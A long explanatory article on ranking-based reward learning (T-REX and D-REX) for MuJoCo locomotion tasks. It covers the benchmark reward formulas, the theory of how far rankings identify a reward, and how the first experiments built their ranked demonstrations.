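# Beating the Demonstrator in Simulated Locomotion: What Ranking-Based Reward Learning Has Shown

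## The locomotion tasks, their rewards and what it means to beat the demonstrator

Ranking-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers the goal of a task from examples at different levels of skill, ranked from worst to best but not scored. The algorithm uses the ranking to fit a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each moment of behaviour. A second algorithm then trains a controller to collect as much of that reward as possible. Much of the evidence that the controller can outperform every example comes from three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which have to run or hop forward in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

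A locomotion task is formally a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for which state follows each action in a given state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Hopper, the state is the body's posture and velocities, the action is a set of torques on three joints, and the physics simulator computes the next state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The value of a policy is its average discounted return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], though benchmark scores usually add up an episode's rewards without discounting. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return.

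Imitation learning instead starts from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the task. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that such a policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average. The policy can do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly random, presumably because the fit averages some of them away.

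Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Many rewards explain any given behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so a method must choose among them, and it usually picks one under which the demonstrations look close to optimal. If the demonstrator crawls, crawling then looks nearly optimal, and a policy trained on that reward will tend to crawl too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw of the existing methods. As an exception, they cite Syed and Schapire's 2008 proof that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if the true reward is linear in hand-made features and the learner knows in advance which features raise it and which lower it.

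A ranking might supply that knowledge. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), by Brown, Goo and colleagues, trains a neural network to give the higher-ranked of two trajectories a higher total reward. It does not require the best demonstration to be good. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), by Brown, Goo and Niekum, produces the ranking automatically by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a cloned policy.

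Each benchmark comes with its own reward function, called the true reward. Experimenters hide it from the learner and use it to rank the demonstrations or score the final policy. A good result means more when that function is hard to guess.

### The true reward, term by term

The formulas below are those of version 5 of the three environments in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library.

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with nine body parts. Six motors drive its thighs, shins and feet, each with a command between −1 and 1. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* gives the reward at each step as forward speed minus a control cost:

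reward = Δx/Δt − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

Here Δx is the distance moved along the x-axis during the step, Δt is 0.05 seconds, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands. The task has no alive bonus, and every episode runs for 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, whatever position the body ends up in.

Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top and three motors. Gymnasium's *Hopper* adds a bonus of 1 for every step in which the body counts as healthy, and the control cost is a hundred times smaller than HalfCheetah's:

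reward = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

The episode ends as soon as the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright, or any other state variable reaches 100 or -100. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts eight seconds.

Ant is a three-dimensional quadruped with eight motors. Gymnasium's *Ant* gives it the same alive bonus, a much heavier control cost and a fourth term for hard contact with the ground:

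reward = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.5 × ‖a‖² − 0.0005 × ‖F‖²

F stands for 78 external force readings, each clipped to the range −1 to 1. The episode ends if the torso's height falls below 0.2 or rises above 1.0.

These formulas limit every term except speed. The table gives the limits, assuming that all motors run at full command for the whole step. It also converts distance into points at a fixed rate per metre, because the forward terms of an episode add up to the total distance divided by Δt.

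| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus per step | none | 1 | 1 |
| Largest control cost per step | 0.6 | 0.003 | 4 |
| Largest contact cost per step | none | none | 0.039 |
| Points per metre of forward progress | 20 | 125 | 20 |
| Length of a full episode | 50 s | 8 s | 50 s |
| Early end | never | fall or tilt | torso too low or too high |

Whether forward speed dominates the reward depends on how fast the body moves. For the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learner on the true reward, and it covered about 199 metres in HalfCheetah, 16 in Hopper and 182 in Ant. If those episodes ran to full length with the step sizes given above, the average speeds were roughly 4, 2 and 3.6 metres per second.

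When HalfCheetah runs at 4 metres per second, the control cost is at most 15% of the forward term, so "go faster" is a fair summary of the task. That summary is less accurate at very low speeds. The best trajectory in the weakest set of HalfCheetah demonstrations in the T-REX paper covered about 12.5 metres, worth 250 points, whereas the control cost over an episode can reach 600 points and is about 200 even for uniformly random commands. The order of the worst demonstrations may therefore depend partly on how hard the motors worked.

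Hopper's control cost is negligible, at most 3 points per episode, but the alive bonus adds 1,000 if the hopper doesn't fall. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the task. A hopper that reaches it without falling needs an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second to earn the rest.

Ant is the awkward case because walking forward can earn less reward than standing still. An ant that keeps its torso at a permitted height with its motors off collects 1 point per step. An ant that walks at half a metre per second with every motor at half command collects 1 point for health and 0.5 for speed but loses 1 to the control penalty, which leaves 0.5 before any contact penalty. Over a full episode, the walking ant travels 25 metres and ends with half the return of the ant that stayed put. Walking earns more than standing still only at higher speeds or with smaller motor commands. The true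 reward in Ant therefore rises with forward progress among good gaits, but among poor gaits it can easily fall as progress increases.

### What the learner gets to observe

In all three tasks the default observation leaves out the x-position but includes the x-velocity, as one of 17 numbers in HalfCheetah, 11 in Hopper and 105 in Ant. Older Gym documentation says the x-coordinate in Ant is "hidden from the algorithm" because the reward is calculated from it, which makes the problem sound harder than it is. The reward depends on the change in position over a step, and a step lasts a few hundredths of a second or less, so the instantaneous x-velocity in the observation is very nearly the same as the average velocity over the step. A reward network that copied only this input would get the forward term almost exactly right.

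The alive bonus is nearly as easy to recover, because Hopper's observation includes the height and angle of the torso, and Ant's includes the height. Only the control cost is missing from the observations. It depends on the action, so a network that receives states alone can learn it only indirectly.

The 2019 experiments ran on older releases in Gym, and Gymnasium lists several changes to Ant since then. Version 4 dropped the contact cost by default, and version 5 restored it. In version 3 and earlier, some releases of the Python interface to MuJoCo returned contact forces of zero. The contact cost is at most 0.039 per step, so these differences hardly affect the return, although they do change the number of inputs. Before version 5, Hopper and Ant also gave the alive bonus on unhealthy steps, but the first unhealthy step ends the episode by default, so the error should be only one point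 per episode.

Larger differences between versions of a task can strongly affect results. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared Gym's Hopper with the DeepMind Control Suite's, where the torso has an extra joint, the reward stays between 0 and 1, and a fall does not end the episode. They ran three reinforcement learning algorithms on both, with 30 random seeds. Soft actor-critic, a standard method, solved Gym's version but did poorly on the other. Two methods that learn a model of the environment matched or beat it in Gym but earned no reward in the Control Suite. Removing early termination from Gym's version lowered the performance of one of those two and barely changed the other algorithms' results, so termination does not explain most of the gap. The study did not test any method that learns from rankings, but it gives reason for caution about assuming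 that a finding on one hopper will hold on another, and even more so on other tasks.

### Beating which demonstration, and by what measure

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues define "better than the demonstrator" in two ways. A policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if it exceeds the highest return among them. A policy can also be judged by how close it comes to the ceiling, the score that reinforcement learning reaches when it trains on the true reward.

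If three demonstrations score 100, 200 and 900, and the ceiling is 5,000, the average demonstration scores 400. A policy that scores 500 beats that average, but so would a policy that faithfully copied the best demonstration without learning a reward. The average is especially easy to beat when the demonstrations come from successive stages of a learner's training, as they do in the T-REX experiments, because the early attempts lower it. A policy that scores 1,000 beats every demonstration but reaches only a fifth of the ceiling. The ceiling is a practical figure rather than a true optimum. It depends on the learning algorithm and how long the experimenters run it, so a policy can in principle exceed it.

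Later papers do not always distinguish between the D-REX paper's two definitions of outperforming the demonstrator. For example, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which presents a method for learning from demonstrators of mixed ability, describes T-REX and D-REX as allowing an agent "to potentially outperform the demonstrator", which fits either definition.

The choice of measure also matters, because distance and true return can rank policies differently. In the locomotion experiments of the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by true return but measured the trained policies by distance, the final x-position of the body. The D-REX paper reports true return. A half-cheetah that covers 60 metres at full command gets 1,200 points for distance and loses 600 to control cost, for a return of 600. Another that covers only 45 metres, with commands of about 0.3, gets 900 points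 and loses 54, for a higher return of 846. In Hopper, a body that covers four metres in two seconds and then falls has a return of about 750, while one that stands still for the full eight seconds has a return of 1,000.

Distance is a more lenient measure than return for a learned reward that captures only forward speed, because it ignores wasted effort. Return can also overstate progress in Hopper and Ant, where a policy can score respectably just by not falling over. Control experiments can separate that effect from real progress at the task.

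### Objectives the three tasks leave out

Many real objectives differ from "run forward". Some have several competing parts, or are best met by behaviour between the possible extremes rather than at one of them. For others, the reward cannot be inferred from just one or two of the learner's inputs.

A target speed is a simple example of a richer objective. Suppose the true reward at each step is minus the gap between the body's speed and 2 metres per second, and three demonstrations run at a steady 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their ranking would be the same if faster were always better, so a learner cannot tell from the ranking which objective is the true one. A learner that infers "faster is better" may train a policy that runs at 4 metres per second, which scores −2 per step, below even the worst demonstration at −1.5. On HalfCheetah's actual reward, the same inference would have looked like a success.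 Demonstrations on both sides of the target could let the learner find it, but the learner would then be interpolating between examples rather than extrapolating beyond them.

Competing objectives are easy to add to the rewards for the same simulated bodies. MO-Gymnasium's *mo hopper* splits Hopper's reward into forward progress, jump height and control cost. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.001, respectively, recover the usual task, while a non-negligible weight on height could create a trade-off between hopping far and hopping high.

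For an objective that is harder to observe, suppose the owner of a running robot wants a gait that spares one of its knees, and ranks each run after inspecting the joint for wear. HalfCheetah's observation contains joint angles and velocities but no measure of load or wear. The learner can fit the owner's ranking only with inputs that happen to correlate with wear in the demonstrations, and those correlations may break once the policy starts to move in new ways. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe preferences that depend on features missing from the learner's observation as one way such learning fails. They use the term reward misidentification for any learned reward that predicts held-out rankings well but yields poor behaviour when a policy optimises it.

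Whether the learner can observe what a reward depends on is independent of whether that reward has a turning point. A reward for holding a target speed has a turning point, even though the x-velocity is in the observation. A penalty on joint wear may have no turning point, since less wear is always better, and still depend on something the learner can't observe. HalfCheetah running at a good pace has neither difficulty, because its true reward mostly rises with a single observed number. The theory and experiments need to establish how much of the reported success of ranking-based methods depends on that fact, and how much would remain with a target speed, a trade-off or a hidden penalty.

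## Theory: what a ranking reveals about reward beyond the demonstrated range

A ranking records only which of the demonstrated runs were better than others. To train a better policy, T-REX needs a reward for every state the policy might reach, including states that appear in no demonstration. Theoretical work on reward learning has shown that comparisons determine very little about rewards outside the demonstrated range, so when a learned reward is correct there, something besides the ranking must help explain why.

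### The ranking loss

T-REX turns the ranking into a classification problem. Write τᵢ ≺ τⱼ if trajectory τⱼ ranks above trajectory τᵢ, and r̂(s) for the number that the reward network gives to state s. Adding up r̂(s) over the states of a trajectory gives its predicted return, Ĵ(τ). In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues define the predicted probability that τⱼ is the better of the two as

P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp Ĵ(τⱼ) / (exp Ĵ(τᵢ) + exp Ĵ(τⱼ))

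where exp is the exponential function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. Only the lead of one trajectory over the other matters. If Ĵ(τⱼ) exceeds Ĵ(τᵢ) by D, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−D)), so a lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

Training then looks for the network weights that minimise the loss

L = −Σ log P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ)

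where the sum runs over the pairs in which τⱼ ranks higher. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two predicted returns are equal, 0.007 if the better trajectory leads by 5, and 5.007 if it trails by 5.

In practice, T-REX compares 50-step snippets rather than whole trajectories, which yields thousands of training pairs from a few demonstrations. Each snippet gets the rank of the run it came from, so some labels are wrong. For example, a stumble from a good run can be ranked above a few good strides from a bad one.

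The true returns affect this loss only through the order they produce. A network that already orders every pair correctly can lower the loss further by multiplying its rewards by ten, which makes every gap between predicted returns ten times larger. If the labels contain no errors, no finite scale minimizes the loss. The size of the learned gaps depends on when training stops and, in the snippet version, also on how many labels are wrong.

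### Three rewards that fit one ranking

With this loss, the target-speed example can be worked through exactly. The demonstrations are the same, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, and there are three candidates for the true reward per step. The speed reward is v, the forward speed. The target reward is −|v − 2|, the negative of the distance between v and 2. The effort reward is v − 0.2v², where 0.2v² represents effort, which rises with speed.

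| Speed (m/s) | Speed reward | Target reward | Effort reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (demonstration) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 (demonstration) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 (demonstration) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 | −1.20 |

Below 2 metres per second, the target reward equals v − 2, which differs from the speed reward only by a constant. This constant cancels when the loss compares two 50-step snippets, because both include it 50 times. For example, a snippet at 1.0 metres per second scores 25 points more than one at 0.5 under either reward. The preference probabilities and the loss are therefore identical, so no number of demonstrations slower than 2 metres per second could distinguish the two rewards.

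Suppose the body's top speed is 6 metres per second. If speed is the true objective, a policy trained on the speed reward scores four times as much as the best demonstration. If the target is the true objective, the same policy scores far less than the worst demonstration.

The effort reward gives the same ranking, with slightly different preference probabilities. The snippet leads between neighbouring demonstrations are 17.5 and 12.5 points rather than 25 and 25, but all put the probability above 99.999%. A ranker who made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes would get the closer pair wrong about once in 270,000 comparisons, so the difference would not show up in a realistic data set. The effort reward peaks at 2.5 metres per second, and at 6 it too falls below every demonstration.

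However, beating the best demonstration doesn't require extrapolating far. Any speed between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second does so under all three rewards. The damage occurs when the optimiser keeps increasing speed because the learned reward doesn't penalise higher speeds. A small improvement on the best demonstration is therefore compatible with many true rewards, but a several-fold improvement requires one that keeps rising well past the demonstrated range.

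The constant that cancelled in the loss can still matter when episodes vary in length. It is harmless in HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length. In Hopper a fall ends the episode, so a learned reward that is negative at every step would encourage an early fall, and a large positive constant would act as an extra alive bonus. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of how people compare behaviour for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the same ambiguity in preference models that sum rewards. In that study, adding 50 artificial comparisons to each data set to compensate for the ambiguity produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

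### How much ambiguity comparisons remove

The standard way to measure how much uncertainty about the reward remains after a ranking is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and find which weights w are consistent with the ranking. Each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin of weight space, so the consistent weights lie in an intersection of half-spaces.

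Suppose the features are v and v², and the reward has the form v − cv². Ranking the run at 1.0 above the run at 0.5 requires c to be below 0.67, and ranking the run at 1.5 above the run at 1.0 requires c to be below 0.4. The values of c that fit both rankings include 0, which gives the speed reward, and 0.2, which gives the effort reward. For positive c the best speed is 1/(2c), so the rankings allow any best speed above 1.25 metres per second.

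A thousand more demonstrations between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second would barely help, because they could only raise the lower limit on the best speed from 1.25 to 1.5. A single run at 3 metres per second, ranked below the run at 1.5, would exclude every value of c below 0.22 and show that the best speed is less than 2.25. But that run would be outside the range the learner was supposed to extrapolate from.

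In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues use this geometry to argue that rankings carry more information than good demonstrations do. In their opening example, an expert choosing among three states always picks the best one. A reward of 1 for that state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choices perfectly, even if one of those two is mediocre and the other disastrous. Ranking all three forces the learned reward to distinguish the mediocre state from the disastrous one. This advantage is real, but it applies to outcomes that are in the ranking.

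Their Proposition 2 generalises the point, stating that a total ranking of all policies in a class leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal. Knowing the optimal policy gives one constraint for every other policy, which is that the optimal one is at least as good. A total ranking contains all of those constraints and adds others, so the set of weights that satisfies them all can only shrink or stay the same.

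The proposition assumes, though, that the ranking includes the optimal policy. Anyone who could supply such a ranking would already have found the best policy, and the learner would have nothing to extrapolate. In the target-speed example, a total ranking would include the run at 6 metres per second and place it either first or last, resolving the ambiguity about the reward. The rankings given to T-REX omit runs beyond the demonstrated range.

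*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Brown co-wrote, proves that unlimited comparisons between any two possible trajectories leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than unlimited optimal demonstrations from the same environment. But with only five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations left less ambiguity than comparisons. An optimal demonstration is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, so it implies many constraints on the reward at once, while a comparison gives only one.

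The choice of pairs to compare also matters. In a second set of grid worlds with lava to avoid, Larian and colleagues found that randomly drawn trajectory pairs rarely differed in how much lava they touched. As a result, many comparisons gave no information about the largest penalty. Deliberately choosing environments and comparisons brought the loss in held-out layouts close to zero. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some reward weights undetermined if no trajectory there varies the relevant features separately.

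### Seven comparisons and what they assume

Corollary 1 in the D-REX paper seems encouraging for small data sets. If each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining false rewards, a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them is left after k comparisons. Removing x% of the ambiguity therefore takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons, so seven are enough to remove 99%.

The derivation assumes that all false rewards are equally easy to eliminate, but a reward close to the true one agrees with it on most comparisons and survives them. With two features and comparison directions drawn uniformly at random, the average fraction of weight directions that survives k comparisons is 1/(k + 1). Seven comparisons then leave one eighth of the possibilities, rather than the 1/128 that repeated halving would leave, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons. Halving is more accurate with hundreds of features, but after seven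 comparisons a typical surviving reward would still disagree with the true one on nearly half of new random comparisons.

Comparisons between successive checkpoints of one learner aren't random either. A later checkpoint usually runs faster than an earlier one, and it may also stay more upright and swing its legs further, so these comparisons rule out much the same rewards. Nine ranked runs make 36 pairs, but for a weighted-sum reward, the eight comparisons between neighbours imply the other 28. Cutting the runs into snippets adds some variety but no new behaviour.

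Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice, and offer D-REX's noise injection as a substitute that produces a wide variety of ranked behaviour. The noisy runs mostly add worse behaviour to the ranking, which helps the learner identify what to avoid but provides little information about speeds above the demonstrator's.

### What unlimited data would settle

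In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked which rewards would be impossible to tell apart even with unlimited data. They found that a ranker who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who doesn't.

Suppose the ranker errs in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, more often when two returns are close. If the learner sees each pair of trajectories ranked many times, it can estimate the gap between their returns from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons, taken over all possible trajectory fragments, determine the reward of every possible transition. Because these fragments vary in length, even the constant in the target-speed example would be identifiable.

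A ranker who never errs provides only an order. Any positive multiple of a reward then fits the rankings as well as the reward itself, and in some environments so does any transformation that preserves the reward's order and zero point. Skalse and colleagues note that ordinal information isn't enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random. For instance, one gait might always reach 2 metres per second, while another reaches 3 half of the time and otherwise ends in a fall. The learner can't work out which gait to prefer just from knowing that 3 is better than 2 and that 2 is better than a fall.

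The T-REX rankings are of the second kind, because each set of demonstrations has one fixed order. The Bradley-Terry formula is a convenient loss there and doesn't describe how anyone made the ranking. Mislabelled snippets restore a little information about how much runs differ in quality, since runs of similar quality produce more of them.

Neither result helps with behaviour that nobody has compared. Skalse and colleagues observe that when a learned reward is transferred to an environment where the reachable states are very different, it will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The same reasoning should apply within one environment to speeds that no demonstration reached.

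In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit the feedback. They point out that most existing methods optimise an arbitrary member of this set as if it were the true reward. They propose instead choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set, and using that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is.

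For the three rewards above and a top speed of 6 metres per second, their rule would pick 4. Compared with the best possible speed, that choice loses 2 points per step if either the speed reward or the target reward is true, and 0.45 if the effort reward is true. It is more cautious than 6, but under the target reward it still scores below every demonstration. With a feasible set this wide, we need more information rather than a better way of choosing within it.

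One possible source is a statement of how good the demonstrations are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards remain possible when the user declares a bound on the demonstrator's shortfall. If the user declared that the best run in the example was at most 1 point per step below the optimum, that would rule out the speed reward, which implies a shortfall of 4.5. It would still allow a scaled-down copy such as 0.1v, so the bound helps only if the scale of the reward is also fixed.

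Human rankers add an ambiguity that the locomotion experiments avoid by ranking on true return. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default leaning towards one option. Any reward function can reproduce the observed choices exactly if it is paired with the right default leanings. The paper concludes that neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger network can separate the person's considered preferences from habit and inattention.

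### From errors in the reward to losses in performance

An imperfect reward can still produce a good policy, and Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper gives a condition under which it must. Let the learned reward be R̂(s) = w·φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let ε(s) be the difference between the true and the learned reward in state s, and ‖ε‖ the largest absolute difference over all states. Write π* for the optimal policy, π̂ for the learned one and J(D) for the average return of the demonstrations, with all returns measured by the true reward. Brown and colleagues prove that the learned policy beats the average demonstration if

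J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The term ε_Φ compares the discounted totals of each feature under π̂ and π*, and takes the largest difference.

The proof splits the learned policy's shortfall, J(π*) − J(π̂), into two parts:

- The difference between the two policies' returns under the learned reward is at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to no more than 1.
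- The difference between the reward errors that the two policies accumulate is at most 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ). Each error lies between −‖ε‖ and ‖ε‖, the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and in the worst case the errors favour one policy at every step and penalise the other.

If the shortfall is smaller than the gap between the optimum and the demonstrations, the learned policy must outperform the demonstrations. If reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy for the learned reward, ε_Φ can drop out, because π̂ then scores at least as well as π* on that reward.

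With a discount of 0.99, the weights add up to 100, so a maximum error of 0.1 per step reduces discounted return by at most 20. That is small in a task like HalfCheetah, where, ignoring control cost, running steadily at 4 metres per second gives a discounted return of 400 and a demonstrator at 1 metre per second gets 100. If 4 metres per second is the best achievable speed and the optimiser finds the best policy for the learned reward, then by the theorem that policy beats the demonstrator even with an error of almost 1.5 per step, which is more than the demonstrator's own reward of 1 per step.

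The difficulty is that the theorem depends on the maximum error over all states, including those outside the demonstrations. Suppose the true objective is the target reward and the network has learned v − 2, which is exactly right at every speed in the demonstrations. At 6 metres per second, the learned reward is 4 and the true reward is −4. The maximum error is therefore 8, which makes the error term 1,600, while the gap between the optimum and the average demonstration is only 100. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over the demonstrations, and the learned policy's true return is in fact −400, compared with −100 for the average demonstration.

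The guarantee also applies only to the average demonstration. The same proof works for the best one if its return replaces J(D), but the gap on the left gets smaller. In the example, the gap falls from 100 to 50, which halves the permitted error from 0.5 to 0.25 per step.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A learned reward of 0.1v differs from v by 5.4 at 6 metres per second, yet it leads to the same policy. Because a ranking doesn't fix the reward's scale, the theorem can give a poor bound even for a reward that leads to the right policy. Bounds of this type also loosen quickly as tasks get longer. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), an error of at most φ per step adds H(H + 1)φ to a bound on the difference between an agent's performance risk in training and in deployment, where H is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps and an error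 of 0.1, that term alone is about 100,000.

### Low error on the data, high loss in use

A learner can't check its error in every state, so it can misidentify the reward. Low error on recorded behaviour doesn't ensure low regret, which is the return a policy loses relative to the best possible policy. In the target-speed example, even a learned reward with no error on the demonstrations gives a regret of 400 units.

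Theorems that connect average error to regret need to assume coverage, meaning that the data include the behaviour the policy will need. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a bound for rewards learned in one environment and used in another. The regret is at most the average error of the estimated value function multiplied by a constant. This constant grows with the length of the task and with the ratio of how often the optimal policy visits each situation to how often that situation appears in the reference data. If the optimal policy visits a situation that the data lack, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

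Other guarantees for learning from comparisons have similar limits. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the error of Bradley-Terry reward models when the behaviour to be judged resembles the training data. It also derives a bound for a method that reweights the data as the policy changes, but reweighting can't help with behaviour that never occurs in the data, because there are no examples to reweight. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also relies on conditions about how the comparisons are designed.

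T-REX is designed to work outside these conditions. Its weakest HalfCheetah demonstrations are many times slower than the ceiling policy, so they almost certainly contain nothing like the best gait. *Imitating the Imperfect* criticises both T-REX and D-REX because they optimise a fixed learned reward, and the agent may encounter states absent from the demonstrations. The criticism is fair in theory, but it applies to HalfCheetah as much as to a target-speed task, so if T-REX succeeds on HalfCheetah, coverage can't be the reason.

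### Why a network might extrapolate correctly anyway

The most likely reason is how neural networks behave outside their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the output of a network built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, where a straight line fitted the networks' predictions with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

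These networks therefore extrapolated linear functions well and failed on most others, including quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even for linear functions, success depended on the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that a network will learn a linear function everywhere if its training inputs extend in all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors were much larger.

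T-REX's reward networks use ReLU units and take x-velocity as an input. It seems reasonable to infer that a network trained on slow runs, having learned that reward rises with speed, will continue that rise at higher speeds in roughly a straight line. The true reward in HalfCheetah is also nearly linear in speed, so the network may extrapolate well there because its default extrapolation happens to match the benchmark's reward.

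The same straight-line extrapolation would fail on the two more complex objectives. Suppose a network reproduced the effort reward perfectly up to 1.5 metres per second, which a ranking cannot ensure. The slope there is 0.4, so a straight line predicts a reward of 2.85 at 6 metres per second, where the true value is −1.2. For the target reward, the demonstrations end before the turning point at 2 metres per second, so nothing in them would make the network's prediction turn there.

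This inference goes beyond what Xu and colleagues proved. Their theorems cover two-layer networks of infinite width trained on numerical targets with squared error, while T-REX's networks are deeper and finite and train on comparisons. Their experiments, however, found the linear pattern across many depths and widths. A more serious gap is that running faster increases the velocities but leaves the torso at about the same height and the joint angles within their limits, so the whole observation doesn't move outward from the origin. The demonstrations also cover few directions, because most show forward movement and none shows fast running, so the condition for learning a linear function everywhere doesn't hold.

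Combinations of features missing from the training data cause a related problem. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so a network may extrapolate from the wrong cue. In demonstrations from a single improving learner, leg speed may rise together with body speed, and the network can attribute the reward to either. A policy might then collect reward by moving its legs faster without travelling further. In HalfCheetah the two are hard to separate physically, which probably makes the mistake less harmful than it would be for an objective such as joint wear.

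The straight-line default also depends on the network's design. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the result for ReLU doesn't automatically carry over to smoother units. With GELU, a common smooth alternative, the network's measured output diverged on both sides of the data, although the behaviour of a single unit suggests it should flatten on one. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that even ReLU networks can extrapolate quadratically rather than linearly at points close to the origin, so how an experimenter centres the inputs may matter.

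*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) reports a larger effect. The outputs of standard networks "explode" outside their training range, but adding a single layer normalisation prevents this. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. With such a network, a speed of 6 metres per second might earn only slightly more learned reward than a speed of 2. That would limit the reward for overshooting on a target-speed task, but it would also weaken the incentive to run fast on HalfCheetah, where the true reward does keep rising linearly with speed.

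## The first experiments: T-REX on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant

The first locomotion test of T-REX used demonstrations far slower than ordinary reinforcement learning could achieve, to test whether a reward network fitted to slow runs would still reward speeds higher than those in its data. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, Brown and colleagues trained policies that travelled further than the best demonstration, even with the poorest set of demonstrations. In Ant, where the goal is also to move forward, the policy trained on the better set of demonstrations travelled less than a seventh as far as the best demonstration.

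### How the demonstrations were made

The demonstrations came from a policy at different stages of training. Brown and colleagues trained the policy on the true reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. They ran 500 updates and saved a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, after every fifth one. Each of these roughly 100 checkpoints generated one trajectory of 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints hardly moved, and the late ones ran well. Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by true return and gave T-REX the ranking but not the returns.

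The T-REX experiments varied the quality of the demonstrations by cutting the sorted list of trajectories at different points. HalfCheetah's stage 1 contains the worst 9 trajectories, stage 2 the worst 12 and stage 3 the worst 24. Hopper's three stages contain the worst 9, 12 and 18, and Ant's two stages contain the worst 12 and 40. Results from different stages are not independent tests because the stages overlap. HalfCheetah's stage 2, for example, is stage 1 plus three better trajectories. A single PPO training run also appears to have produced all the demonstrations for each task.

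### From the ranking to a policy

T-REX receives the states in each trajectory but not the actions. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets from the ranked runs. The nine runs in HalfCheetah's stage 1 form 36 pairs, so each pair of runs supplied about 140 snippet comparisons. The forty runs in Ant's stage 2 form 780 pairs, so each supplied only about six.

A snippet lasts 2.5 simulated seconds in HalfCheetah and Ant but only 0.4 seconds in Hopper, which is probably not much more than one hop. Many Hopper comparisons may therefore compare a take-off in one run with a landing in another, and the labels don't reflect this difference.

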